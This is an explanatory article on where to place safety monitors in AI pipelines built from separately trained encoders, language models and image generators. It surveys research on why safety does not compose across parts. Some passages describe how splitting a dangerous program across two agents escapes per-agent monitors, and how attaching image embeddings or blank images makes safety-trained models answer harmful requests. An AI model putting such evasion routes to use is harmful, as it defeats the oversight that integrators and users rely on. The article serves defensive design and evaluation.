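# Where to place oversight in AI pipelines built from separately trained models

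## The parts of a pipeline and the joints between them

A multimodal AI product handles more than one kind of material. For example, it may take in a photograph and a spoken question and return text, speech or a picture. Some of these products run on one model, but many are pipelines, in which several separately trained models run in sequence and each passes its output to the next. Each model is a component of the pipeline, and an interface is the point where one component's output becomes another's input. The integrator is the organisation that joins the components and offers the result to users, and it may not have trained any of them.

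Le Chat, the chat assistant from language-model developer Mistral AI, is an everyday example. Its pictures come from image models made by another company, Black Forest Labs, according to Mistral AI's *Create and edit images in le Chat*. In November 2026, Adobe's design programs offered image and video generators from Google, OpenAI, Runway, Kuaishou and others, synthetic voices from ElevenLabs, and language models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

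Companies have always built software from other companies' parts, but trained models differ from other parts in a way that matters for safety. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) distinguish scripts and configuration files, whose behaviour an engineer can work out by reading them, from trained models, whose behaviour depends on learned numbers and can't be worked out that way. An integrator can instead test a model and watch what passes through its interfaces. A monitor is a check, usually another model, that reads what passes a chosen point and can flag or block it. How the components are joined determines where a monitor can be placed.

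### Why companies assemble

Cost is the most obvious reason to build a pipeline from existing models. *NExT-GPT* (Wu, Fei and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that takes in and produces text, images, audio and video. The team trained about 155 million of its roughly 12.4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a little over 1 percent, and took the rest ready-made from other developers. Adobe's reasons are commercial. Its customers ask for a choice of models, and it picks partners based on demand, feasibility and quality.

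Control is another reason to chain separate models, though in speech the chain adds some delay. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch*, chained a speech recogniser from Deepgram, an open language model and a voice from ElevenLabs. Each component streams its output, so the voice starts on the first sentence while the language model is still writing the next. They report 755 milliseconds to the first sound, against 702 for Qwen3-Omni, a single model that takes in and produces speech, on its developer's cloud service. The comparison slightly favours the chain because the 755 milliseconds leave out speech recognition; the team estimates a median of 947 with it included. On the team's own hardware, the full Qwen3-Omni took about 146 seconds because no fast software yet existed for running its speech component there. They say every production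 voice agent at the time was a chain of separate models.

### One request, four organisations

One example is an assistant that takes a photo and a spoken question, answers in text and draws a picture. Developer A supplies two encoders, one for images and one for speech. An encoder is a model that turns an image, sound or text into a list of numbers (an embedding) for another model to use. Developer B supplies the language model. Developer C supplies an image generator, a model that produces new content from text or embeddings. C's generator comes with its own text encoder and decoder. The decoder is the last component and turns internal numbers into pixels. D, the integrator, has downloaded A's and B's models and runs them on its own machines, while C's generator runs on C's servers and D pays for each picture.

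A user photographs a windowsill of wilting plants, asks aloud which one needs moving, and wants a sketch of the new arrangement. A's encoders turn the photo and the recording into embeddings. B's language model cannot use these directly, so a small trained layer called a projector converts each set into a form it accepts. D trained the projectors itself, because each one fits only a particular encoder and a particular language model. B's model then writes an answer for the user and a description of the sketch. D sends the description to C, whose text encoder turns it into embeddings. C's generator uses those to produce a compressed numerical version of the picture, and its decoder turns that into pixels. D shows the user the answer and the sketch.

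A and B see none of this request because their models run on D's machines. C sees one description and returns one picture. Only D has the photo, the question, the answer and the sketch.

### The joint on the input side

LLaVA is the usual example of an encoder joined to a language model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built it from CLIP, an image encoder, and Vicuna, an open language model. A language model does its work on numbers: it first swaps each piece of a word for an embedding from a table it has learned. LLaVA inserts the picture at this point. The encoder *g* turns an image *X* into a grid of features, *Z* = *g*(*X*). The projector is a single matrix *W*, and multiplication gives

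*H* = *W* · *Z*

where each vector in *H* has the same length as a word's embedding. The language model receives *H* in the same sequence as the words of the question and continues from there. The vectors occupy the place of words without having to match any actual word.

Liu and colleagues trained the system in two stages. In the first, they froze the encoder and the language model and adjusted only *W*, on 595,000 pairs of images and captions, until the language model could produce the caption from the projected image. In the second, they kept the encoder frozen and adjusted *W* and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions and answers about images. GPT-4 had written these examples from captions and object coordinates, without seeing the images.

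The first stage leaves B's model unchanged but sends training signals back through it, so D needs B's weights and cannot rely on a service that only accepts and returns text. After the second stage, the language model in the product is no longer the one B released and tested. Attaching an encoder can also weaken the refusals that B trained into the model.

The projector can be very simple. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of models that combine vision and language, describes LLaVA's as a small multilayer network and attributes most of the system's ability to the instruction training. The projector's design still affects what it passes on. NExT-GPT's projector groups patches of an image into concepts before passing them on. Replacing it with a plain linear layer lowered the score on a standard test of questions about images from 66.7 to 63.8.

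### The joint on the output side

A language model can drive a generator with text, as B drives C. The generator's text encoder converts the text into a form the generator can use, so neither model needs to be adapted to the other. NExT-GPT, which has joints on both its input and output sides, uses embeddings instead. Its input side resembles LLaVA's: ImageBind, an encoder that handles images, audio and video, feeds a projector, which feeds the language model, Vicuna. On the output side, Vicuna writes ordinary text and adds special signal tokens when the reply calls for a picture. These tokens switch on the image generator, and their internal representations encode what to draw. An output projector of about 31 million parameters converts these representations into the form that the generator expects. Stable Diffusion then makes the image. AudioLDM and Zeroscope do the same for audio and video.

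Each generator had learned to follow embeddings from its own text encoder, so Wu and colleagues trained the output projectors to bring each projected signal close to the embedding that encoder gives for the same caption. Training also aimed to produce the signal tokens at the right moment and to help the generator recover the right image from noise. The generators stayed frozen. In the finished system, the signal replaces the text encoder's output, so the instruction for the picture need never be written as a sentence.

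The argument for this design is that text loses detail and that a chain of text messages passes each model's errors on to the next. To test it, the team had GPT-4 write 100 complex instructions and asked five volunteers to judge the results. The volunteers rated NExT-GPT above two existing systems and a version of itself that wrote captions for the generators. The test was small, used 2023 models and was run by the system's own builders, but the design has lasted. *Can Unified Generation and Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence Across Different Output* (2026) lists BLIP3-o and Qwen-Image among the systems in which a language model passes an embedding to an attached image generator, and cites the reuse of pretrained components as an advantage.

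C's component may itself be a pipeline. In *FLUX.2* (2025), Black Forest Labs combines its own image-making model with a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, which interprets the prompt, and a separate part that converts between pixels and compressed numbers. An integrator who buys the generator from Black Forest Labs therefore also takes on Mistral's language model.

Speech systems involve the same choice between text and embeddings, and one developer has changed its design between versions. In the Qwen omni models, a part called the Thinker writes text and a part called the Talker produces speech. Qiu and colleagues explain that in Qwen2.5-Omni the Talker worked from the Thinker's internal states. According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the Talker stopped using the Thinker's representations of text, partly so that outside modules such as safety filters could change the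 text before it was spoken. It still received audio and visual features directly. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes the Talker as taking the Thinker's text and the multimodal inputs, but the overview diagram again shows high-level representations passing directly from the Thinker to the Talker. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) has the same direct link. An integrator whose safety plan depends on filtering the text before speech has to check whether, in the exact version in use, the Thinker passes anything besides text to the Talker.

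### One model for everything

The alternative is a single model trained on all the modalities. *AR-Omni* (2026) converts text, speech and images into tokens from one joint vocabulary, and one model generates them in a single stream. The model doesn't send drawing instructions to a second model, so there is no interface where overseers could intercept them.

Product labels don't reliably show how a model is built. Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, point out that "native" can describe training, when a model learns from all modalities from the beginning, or structure, when images go in and out without external encoders. Their own model is native in structure, but they started it from an existing language model. The term "unified" is even looser. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026),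 a survey, finds that unified models generally break down into an encoder, a central model and a decoder, and *Reversing the Flow* (2026) includes designs in which small adapters connect a language model to an external image generator. For oversight, it is more useful to know which parts were trained separately and what passes between them.

Single models have an advantage in quality. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026) notes that in early pipelines, training had no good way to trace a fault in the final picture back across the joint. Wu and colleagues measured the difference on image edits that require reasoning. They compared a single model with a pipeline in which a planner wrote an explicit instruction and an executor carried it out. All the models started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same examples. The single model scored 18.88 against the pipeline's 16.66 on one benchmark and 68.33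 against 66.48 on the other, although the pipeline did better on the first benchmark's logical puzzles, 11.76 against 9.41. Since one team trained every part, the result measures the quality lost by splitting the work, and a product built from unrelated developers' models may lose more. Even so, a gap of about two points will not deter many integrators from assembling pipelines.

OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* lists both the single speech model and the chain of separate stages as current options. It also lists a hybrid in which a live voice model handles the conversation and another model, which may come from a different provider, does the reasoning.

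### What the interfaces carry

Readable text is the easiest thing for a person or a monitor to inspect, and everyone who handles it can do so. OpenAI recommends the chained design to developers who want to store a transcript, run policy checks before the language model responds, or hold back speech until the system has an approved answer. When a customer picks a partner's model, Adobe sends the partner the text prompt and any reference files, which it describes as the minimum needed to produce an output. The partner can check that material but can't see the rest of the customer's project.

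A person who looks at an embedding sees only numbers, and a monitor can interpret it only after training on output from the encoder that produced it. Cesarano and Monperrus describe the same problem in search systems, where an index works only with the embedding model that produced it and no specification records this dependence. Access is also limited, because only an organisation that runs the components can capture what passes between them. For example, Black Forest Labs sells FLUX.2 as a hosted service and also offers a version with downloadable weights. An integrator that downloads the model can inspect what passes between its parts, while a customer of the hosted service sees only the prompt and the resulting picture.

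Any person who receives finished images or sound can judge them directly, but an automatic monitor needs its own encoder to do so.

### Where a monitor could sit

The windowsill request passes a number of points at which somebody could place a monitor. Not all of them are open to D.

| Position | What the monitor reads | Who can place it |
|---|---|---|
| At the entrance | The photo and the recording | D |
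| On a transcript | Text that a separate speech recogniser makes from the recording | D, if it adds a recogniser |
| Between A's encoders and B's model | Embeddings, before or after the projector | D, which runs both |
| Inside B's model | Internal numbers while the model writes | D, which holds B's weights |
| On the answer | The text meant for the user | D |
| On the instruction to C | The description of the sketch | D before sending it, C on receiving it |
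| Inside C's generator | The text encoder's embeddings, or the picture before decoding | C; D only if it runs the generator itself |
| On the finished picture | Pixels | C before sending it, D on receiving it |
| Across the whole request | Photo, recording, answer, instruction and picture together | D |

Two of these positions depend on design choices that D may have made for reasons unrelated to oversight. If D replaced the written description with embeddings, as in NExT-GPT, it would have to run C's generator itself, and the monitor on the instruction would have no text to read. B's model works from the embeddings of the recording and never receives the transcript, so a monitor on the transcript checks a second model's version of what the user said.

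## Deciding which safety claims can be made part by part

D, the integrator in the windowsill example, may have separate test results for A's encoders, B's language model and C's generator. Whether D can learn anything about the finished assistant from them depends on what the tests measured. A property composes if the whole system has it whenever every component has it. Keeping no copy of the user's photo clearly composes, because if no component keeps one and D's own software doesn't either, the assistant keeps none. Responding within a second doesn't, because the chain can take four seconds even when every component meets that limit. Most safety properties are less obvious, so D has to check whether each one composes.

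### How two safe components can make an unsafe whole

The simplest negative result, from Spera's *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026), treats a system as a set of capabilities, such as searching for flights or reading a user's profile. Each capability is a node, and rules connect the nodes. A rule has a set of preconditions *S* and a set of effects *T*. It fires only when the system has every capability in *S*, and the system then permanently gains everything in *T*.

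To find everything a system can do, start with its initial capabilities, *A*, and apply the rules over and over:

*C*₀ = *A*

*C*ᵢ₊₁ = *C*ᵢ plus the effects *T* of every rule whose preconditions *S* all lie in *C*ᵢ

The computation stops when a round adds nothing. The final set is the closure of *A*, written cl(*A*).

Spera gives the example of a travel assistant that starts with two capabilities, interpreting a request and reading the user's profile. In the first round, interpreting the request unlocks flight search, hotel search and a visa check. In the second, the profile and the two searches together make price comparison possible. In the third, a price and a visa clearance allow a flight booking, while a price alone allows a hotel booking. After five rounds the assistant has twelve capabilities, the last of which is a discounted package that needs a flight, a hotel and insurance together.

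For safety, choose a set of forbidden capabilities and call *A* safe if its closure contains none of them. The counterexample needs only three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, and one rule: *u*₁ and *u*₂ together produce *f*. Only *f* is forbidden. Then

cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}

cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}

cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}

Two components can each be safe alone but unsafe together. Suppose one names the person in a photograph and the other finds an address from a name. Together they can tell a user where a stranger in a photograph lives, which the pipeline is forbidden to do. A tester who examines either component alone never sees this happen.

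Safe components can form an unsafe whole only because some rules have joint preconditions, which require several capabilities at once. If every rule had a single precondition, anything the joined system could do would follow from a capability that one component already had. An integrator can therefore list the capabilities required for each outcome it wants to forbid and check whether they come from different components.

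Joint preconditions are common in ordinary tool use. Spera examined 900 traces (records of multi-step tasks done with software tools) and found at least one joint dependency in 42.6 percent of them. The rate was 47.4 percent in the public collection ToolBench and 36.5 percent in another, TaskBench. An automated rule identified the dependencies in ToolBench, with a tenth of the traces checked by hand. Replications on two more collections were still pending. The overall figure includes harmless dependencies, such as needing a price before booking a flight, so it doesn't measure how often harm occurs.

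Spera concedes that the counterexample is deliberately minimal and that the mathematics is old. Security researchers have studied for decades how an intruder can combine small permissions into a large one. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) shows that the model is equivalent to a simple fragment of Datalog, a long-established rule language from database research.

The counterexample is sound, but parts of the theory around it are not. One theorem in the first paper, that added capabilities bring diminishing returns, fails in the three-capability example, where *u*₁ and *u*₂ each add one capability alone but add three together. An unsafe set is minimal if removing any one member would make it safe. Checking this takes only one run of the closure on the full set and one with each member left out, though another theorem classes the problem as computationally hard. Listing all the minimal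 unsafe sets is hard, because a large system can have a great many. A provisional patent covers the method, and an integrator who finds it in a product should check which theorems the product relies on.

A proof about sets of capabilities also leaves out much of how trained models behave. It treats each capability as either present or absent, but a trained model may name the person in one photo and fail on the next. People have to specify the rules and forbidden outcomes in advance, and they can't read them off a model's weights. The proof also assumes that each component contributes exactly the capabilities it had alone, but attaching an encoder to a language model can weaken the language model's refusals. Spera leaves rules that fire only with some probability as an open problem. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee based on component checks alone, but it doesn't estimate how often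 a particular pipeline will do harm.

### Approved lists and partial views

In *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove a similar result for agents that run programs and send each other messages. They define a family of senders and a family of receivers. Sender *k* sends the number *k* and stops. Receiver *k* runs a dangerous program if it receives *k*, and otherwise does nothing. Each agent is safe alone, because senders never run a program and a receiver without a partner never gets a message. Sender *i* and receiver *j* are dangerous together exactly when *i* = *j*.

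Anyone buying components therefore cannot rely on an approved list to show exactly which pairs are safe together. Suppose two agents were safe together exactly when both were on the list. Sender 1 and receiver 2 are safe together, so both would be on it, and so would sender 2 and receiver 1. Sender 1 and receiver 1 would then both be on the list, but together they run the dangerous program. An integrator has to approve combinations rather than individual components.

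The receiver passed its test only because nobody sent it a message. A tester who fed it the output of its actual partner would have found the danger. Better testing of the parts would not help with Franco and Gershenson's second construction, which splits a dangerous program into two pieces, each not dangerous on its own. One agent runs the first piece and sends the result to another, which runs the second. Neither agent runs a dangerous program whatever it receives, so a monitor attached to either one has nothing to flag. A monitor with access to both agents' records could at least examine the whole program. In the windowsill pipeline, only D has the records to do this.

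Checking the whole system is possible in principle if its memory, message sizes and running time all have limits, because a finite system must eventually stop or repeat itself. But the number of states to check grows exponentially with memory and multiplies with each added agent. These are worst-case results about agents designed to fail. A real product may still have a low failure rate, but its integrator will have to find that out by sampling.

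The problem is much older than language models. As Franco and Gershenson recount, McCullough showed that connecting two computer systems that had each passed as secure can produce an insecure one. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) found much higher rates of misuse when models that were each safe alone were combined than when either was used by itself.

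### Fairness

Fairness can't be established part by part either. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) showed that fair classifiers (models that sort people or cases into categories) can make an unfair system, and that a designer can sometimes build a fair system from parts that look unfair. They worked mainly with individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people. They also found that many group-based definitions of fairness give misleading signals when components are combined.

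Two filters can each treat speakers of different accents equally but treat them unequally when combined. Suppose both filters check every spoken request, either can block it, and each wrongly blocks 10 percent of harmless requests from speakers of either of two accents. With the first accent, both filters err on the same requests, so together they block 10 percent of harmless requests. With the second, they err on different requests, so together they block 20 percent.

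D would have to compare the assistant's final behaviour across accents. *Fairness Under Composition* also gives a reason not to reject a component merely because it looks unfair alone, since a later component may correct the imbalance. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (2020) describes work by Bower and colleagues that judges fairness at the end of a series of decisions.

### Privacy loss adds up

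Differential privacy is the best-known property that composes with a simple rule. It limits how much any one person's record can affect the result of a computation, such as a trained model. A training method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *x* and *x′* that differ in one person's record, and any set *R* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*x*) is in *R*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*x′*) is in *R*]

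A small ε means that the result would have been almost as likely without that person's record.

Now suppose A trains an encoder and B trains a language model on the same records, with separate randomness and privacy losses ε₁ and ε₂. Changing one record multiplies the probability of any encoder by at most e^ε₁ and that of any language model by at most e^ε₂. For the two results together the factor is at most

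e^ε₁ · e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂)

so the losses add. With losses of 1 and 2, the pair has a loss of at most 3. Later processing that never returns to the records adds nothing, however D wires the two models together.

The rule works because the definition holds whatever anyone does with the result afterwards. But the rule protects only the people in those training records, not the photo a user uploads today or any unprotected data D used to train the projectors.

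### Contracts between components

Most safety claims hold only for certain kinds of input, so a usable claim has to name them. In this technical sense, a contract is a statement of what a component guarantees about its output, given stated assumptions about its input. (Whether a supplier owes the integrator such a statement is a question about duties between companies.)

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a chain of contracts for AI agents, using a care-home robot as its example. One layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and the home's policies. Another checks that conditions in the building permit the robot to act, and a third controls its movements. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption, and each guarantee holds with a stated probability. The paper's numbers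 are illustrative, but the logic applies to any chain.

Two contracts don't fit together automatically. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, give four conditions, which for B's language model and C's generator come to this:

- B's output is of a type that C accepts.
- B's guarantee, together with whatever D ensures at the handoff, implies everything C assumes.
- B's rules permit nothing that C's rules prohibit.
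- If B's model breaks a rule and then corrects itself, the corrected output still meets C's assumptions.

The second condition is easy to miss. Say B guarantees that the drawing instruction asks for nothing forbidden, and C guarantees a harmless picture if the instruction asks for nothing forbidden and is in English. If a user speaks Portuguese and B's model writes the instruction in Portuguese, neither supplier has broken a promise, but C's guarantee doesn't apply, so D can't make any safety claim about the picture. D could translate the instruction into English before sending it to C, or ask C to test more languages.

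Contracts can also be nested. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) combines the guarantees of two modules, checks whatever joins them, and then treats the result as a single module in the next step. This suits a component such as FLUX.2, which contains another developer's language model. The method also records which guarantees depend on each condition, so when a condition changes, an engineer can find the contracts that need new evidence.

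### Adding the failure rates

If the contracts fit together, the components' failure rates give an upper limit on the failure rate of the chain. Let *F*ᵢ be the event that component *i* breaks its guarantee on a request, and let *f*ᵢ be its probability. Suppose the last guarantee is the safety property D wants. If every component keeps its guarantee, the final output is safe, so the chain can fail only when at least one component does:

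Pr(chain fails) ≤ Pr(*F*₁ or *F*₂ or … or *F*ₙ) ≤ *f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ

The last step holds because the sum counts a request once for each component that fails on it. This means it includes every request with a failure at least once, so it can't be too low.

If an encoder fails on 1 percent of requests, a language model on 2 percent and a generator on 1 percent, a chain of the three fails on at most 4 percent. It reaches that maximum when all the failures fall on different requests. Bensalem and colleagues state the same bound in terms of success rates. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, adds two separate guarantees about an AI system in this way and describes the result as valid but looser than a joint analysis would give.

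The bound does not assume that the components fail independently. Assuming independence, D could multiply the success rates, 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99, and get a failure rate of 3.95 percent. Because the components' failure rates are low, this is only slightly below the bound of 4 percent.

It is also risky to assume that the models fail independently. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 test tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed in 90 percent of the tasks where at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap, but choosing one from a different company did not reduce it significantly further. Shared failures help in a chain because they leave more requests unaffected by any failure, but they hurt when the second model is supposed to catch the first one's mistakes.

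The sum does need a failure rate for each component, measured on the inputs that component receives. Suppose B measured its 2 percent on clear daytime photos, but 5 percent of the photos the assistant's users send are too dark to resemble them. If the language model fails on 30 percent of those dark photos, they add 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5 percentage points, and the bound rises from 4 to 5.5 percent. The exact sum is 5.4 percent, because the 2 percent rate now applies to only 95 percent of requests. If D knows how many photos are too dark but not how often the model fails on them, it has to count them all as failures, and the bound becomes 9 percent.

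Harm can also occur when no component has broken its guarantee. The full bound therefore has one more term:

Pr(harm) ≤ *f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ + Pr(harm although every guarantee held)

That last term includes Spera's joint capability, as well as cases like a picture and a caption that are harmful only together. Component tests can't estimate this term, so an integrator has to run the whole pipeline and judge its output.

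Measured rates are uncertain. If a tester runs about 300 randomly chosen requests and sees no failure, the tester can claim a failure rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. To make three such claims jointly at that confidence, the tester needs about 410 failure-free tests of each component, and the combined limit for the chain is then 3 percent. About 300 failure-free end-to-end tests would support a limit of 1 percent for the whole assistant, including any harm that arises without a broken guarantee, provided that the judge recognises it. So where D can run the full pipeline, it should measure the failure rate end to end and use the component rates to help find where failures start.

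When nobody can run the whole chain in advance, the sum of the components' failure rates may be too loose a bound to use. For four components that each fail 25 percent of the time, it allows a failure rate of 100 percent. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that nobody can tighten the bound from the individual rates alone, because failures that never coincide would add up to the full sum.

Records of which components succeed on the same requests can tighten the guarantee on a pipeline's success rate. In one four-stage test, the guaranteed rate was 24.6 percent when the calculation used single components and pairs, and 41.2 percent when it also used groups of three. The usual shortcut of fitting a statistical model of how failures coincide can mislead. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed two cases with identical success rates for every component and every pair. The fitted model gave 39.2 percent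 for both, which was correct for one, but the true rate for the other was 33.0 percent. More data on single components and pairs would not correct this error, though it would make the estimate look more precise.

### Alignment and corrigibility

Alignment means a system pursues what people intend it to, and corrigibility means it accepts correction and shutdown. Both are hard to put in a contract because they concern behaviour in situations nobody has listed.

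An argument from electronics suggests that neither understanding nor the absence of goals carries over from the parts to the whole. An engineer can understand transistors, how they connect to form a processor, and the code that trains a neural network on that processor, and still not understand what the trained network is doing. No transistor has goals, yet people may build a machine with goals out of transistors. Inspecting each logic gate while a malicious program ran would reveal nothing wrong, because every gate would be working correctly.

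The one exception to this argument is a system whose parts are very capable agents. Each may be able to predict how the whole system will behave, and agents that want it to stay correctable could coordinate to keep it so. Parts with a narrow view can't do this. Large organisations have the same problem when well-meaning specialists, each seeing only part of the work, produce a result that none of them would have chosen.

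This is awkward for plans to make AI safe by dividing its work into pieces small enough to oversee. Ought's *Factored Cognition* explores a version in which individuals who don't know the big picture each contribute a small piece towards solving a hard problem. Defenders grant that understandable pieces don't automatically make an understandable whole. They claim that designers can combine the pieces in a way that keeps the whole understandable, as people already do with chip factories and the Linux kernel, and that the remaining work is mostly engineering. Sceptics doubt that anyone understands those systems well enough to give firm guarantees about them.

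A good part of the disagreement is about interfaces. A system is more likely to behave well if it has a small number of well-behaved components, joined by interfaces with few unexpected interactions. People who think ordinary language makes a good interface tend to be optimistic about dividing up the work. Others object that language loses too much, because clients regularly fail to explain what they want even to a supplier who understands every word. Another response, from safety engineering, is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), in which analysts map which part of a system controls which process and what feedback it gets, then examine how each controller could make the whole system unsafe.

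D's assistant has only a few components, and D can read the instruction that B's model sends to C's generator. These conditions are relatively favorable for making safety claims part by part. The connection between A's encoders and B's model is less favorable. If B trained and tested its model's refusals only on written requests, D has no evidence yet that the model will refuse the same requests when they arrive as embeddings.

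## Checking the input side: encoders attached to a safety-trained language model

A language model that refuses a harmful written request will often answer it when a picture is attached, even if the picture is an unrelated photo or a blank rectangle.

### The same request with and without a picture

The clearest measurements come from Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*. They took 1,110 harmful written requests, each paired with a harmless photo that wasn't needed for the answer, and ran every request in five forms. All three systems they tested attach CLIP to Vicuna, as LLaVA does. The table gives the percentage of answers that another language model, Llama 3.1, judged unsafe.

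| What came with the request | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original photo | 61.5 | 31.8 | 57.1 |
| The photo with heavy noise | 57.2 | 32.9 | 55.3 |
| A blank image | 56.9 | 38.5 | 52.4 |
| A written caption, no image | 5.5 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Nothing | 1.9 | 0.7 | 4.1 |

A blank image weakened refusals about as much as the photo did, so the photo's content was not the main cause. Training a language model to work with an encoder can also weaken its refusals, but that doesn't explain these differences, because each column comes from one model after that training. A caption describing the photo in ordinary words left most refusals in place, so the image embeddings are the remaining explanation.

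The effect was smaller on a second set of 330 requests, which people had written to get around refusals. The 7B model gave unsafe answers to 12.7 percent of these as text alone and 21.5 percent with a photo. An integrator can't assume that the loss measured on one set of requests will be the same on another.

The likely explanation is that safety training on text teaches the model to refuse when its hidden states resemble those that harmful text produces, and the projector's output moves them into a region that this training hardly covered. The hidden states are lists of numbers, one for each input position, that the model updates layer by layer. When Liu and colleagues plotted the states at the last input position, requests with an image, blank or not, fell in a clearly different area from requests without one.

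### Moving the states back

If the shift causes the lost refusals, reversing it should restore them. Let *h*ₒ be the hidden state for the request with the user's photo, *h*_c the state for the same request with a meaningless image, and *h*ₜ the state for the text alone. The corrected state is

*h*\* = *h*ₒ + α(*h*ₜ − *h*_c)

where α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 1 this becomes *h*ₜ + (*h*ₒ − *h*_c), which is the text-only state plus whatever the photo adds beyond a meaningless image. (A later formula in the paper has the opposite sign, which contradicts the derivation.)

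The correction cut the 7B model's unsafe answers from 61.5 to 3.2 percent and lowered its score on a test of science questions by about two points. It changes no weights, but computing it for each request means running the model on the extra versions too. A variant that needs less computation estimates one direction from a set of examples and reuses it, which brought the rate of unsafe answers down to 5.4 percent. Doubling the strength to α = 2 pushed the states too far and damaged the answers.

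Results on other tests were much weaker. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, applied the correction to a LLaVA model on seven tests, and the average unsafe rate fell only from 50.4 to 45.2 percent. On the three tests with openly harmful wording, the rate fell by 8 to 18 percentage points. In the other four, the harmful content is in the picture and the wording is innocent, and the unsafe rate rose on three of those. This makes sense because moving a state towards its text-only version can't produce a refusal that the text alone wouldn't trigger.

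### Narrowing the gap in training

Yang and colleagues' own method acts earlier, while the projector is learning to turn images into something the language model can caption. In the ordinary LLaVA model, the distance between image vectors and text vectors was more than 30 times the distance between text vectors. The method adds a penalty for that distance to the usual training loss:

*L* = *L*_caption + λ · (average of ‖*v* − *t*‖² over all image vectors *v* and text vectors *t*)

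A short warm-up sets λ so that the two terms start at a similar size. Only the projector changes at this stage, so the penalty adds little training time. The method needs no examples of harmful requests.

The widely quoted gain of 16.3 percentage points is the best result for LLaVA, a fall from 68.3 to 52.0 percent on one test. The average over all seven tests fell by 5.6 points, to 44.8 percent, and the results on two tests hardly changed. Vicuna without an encoder averaged 12.4 percent, so the method closed about a seventh of the gap. It lowered the average more on two other systems, by 8.9 points on ShareGPT4V and by 24.3 points on MiniGPT-4, though MiniGPT-4 could follow only three of the tests. LLaVA's average score for ordinary ability fell slightly, from 49.6 to 48.5.

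When Yang and colleagues applied the penalty during the later instruction training instead, the test result that had dropped to 52 percent stayed at 67 percent. D trained its own projectors and could have used the method, but an integrator who buys a finished vision-language model would have to redo its training from the projector onwards to use it.

### Hazards that the model sees and then ignores

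Some requests are dangerous only because of what the picture shows, such as when a user asks "Can I cross now?" and the traffic light is red. A model can fail on these requests even if it has kept all its refusal behavior. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) built 60 pairs of photos that were identical except for one small region, such as the light. For each photo, a model had to say whether the request was safe and, separately, answer a factual question such as whether the light was red.

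Three open-weight models (Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B) together judged 78 unsafe photos to be safe. They got the factual question right in 61 of those cases. Two newer models, Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer, did the same in 47 of 56 cases.

To find where the hazard got lost, the team copied hidden states from the run on the safe photo into the run on the unsafe one, a few positions and one layer at a time. They measured how far the verdict moved:

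recovery = (*P*_patched − *P*_unsafe) / (*P*_safe − *P*_unsafe)

Each *P* is the probability of the answer "safe". A recovery of 0 means the copied states made no difference, and 1 means they fully restored the safe verdict.

In pairs that the models judged correctly, the verdict depended on the changed region of the photo in the early layers and on the text after the photo in the middle layers. From a point between 54 and 70 percent of the way through the model, copying the single state at the final position restored at least 91 percent of the safe verdict. That position took almost nothing directly from the photo. When the team cut it off from every image position, at least 92 percent of the difference between the two verdicts remained. When they cut off the text after the photo instead, only 24 to 56 percent remained, depending on the model.

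The missed hazards were lost at this middle step. The changed region of the photo registered as strongly as in the correct cases, but the states of the text after it moved only 9 to 20 percent as far towards "unsafe". With the factual question, they moved 75 to 85 percent as far. So the encoder and projector had passed on the information about the hazard, but the language model failed to use it when the question was about safety. A sharper encoder wouldn't help with these cases. A monitor trained on the state at the final position wouldn't help either, because such a monitor largely reproduced the model's own verdicts, including its mistakes.

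Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues then strengthened the attention from the text to the parts of the image that pushed the models most towards an "unsafe" verdict. This recovered 32 of 59 hazards that the models had seen but failed to flag, while the best alternative recovered 18. The fix needs access to the model's weights. The team tested it on yes-or-no verdicts, so it is still unclear how much it would improve free conversation.

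### Sound, video and the effect of safety training

Speech and video bring the same problem, with a complication in the measuring. A model that can't make out a recording will rarely give a harmful answer to it, and so it looks safe. Pan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-SafetyBench*, deal with this by first asking the model a neutral question about what it sees or hears. They count only the requests it understood:

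harmful rate = harmful answers to understood requests / understood requests

If a model understands 40 of 100 spoken requests and answers 12 of those harmfully, its harmful response rate is 30 percent, because the rate includes only requests the model understood. Counting all 100 requests would give 12 percent.

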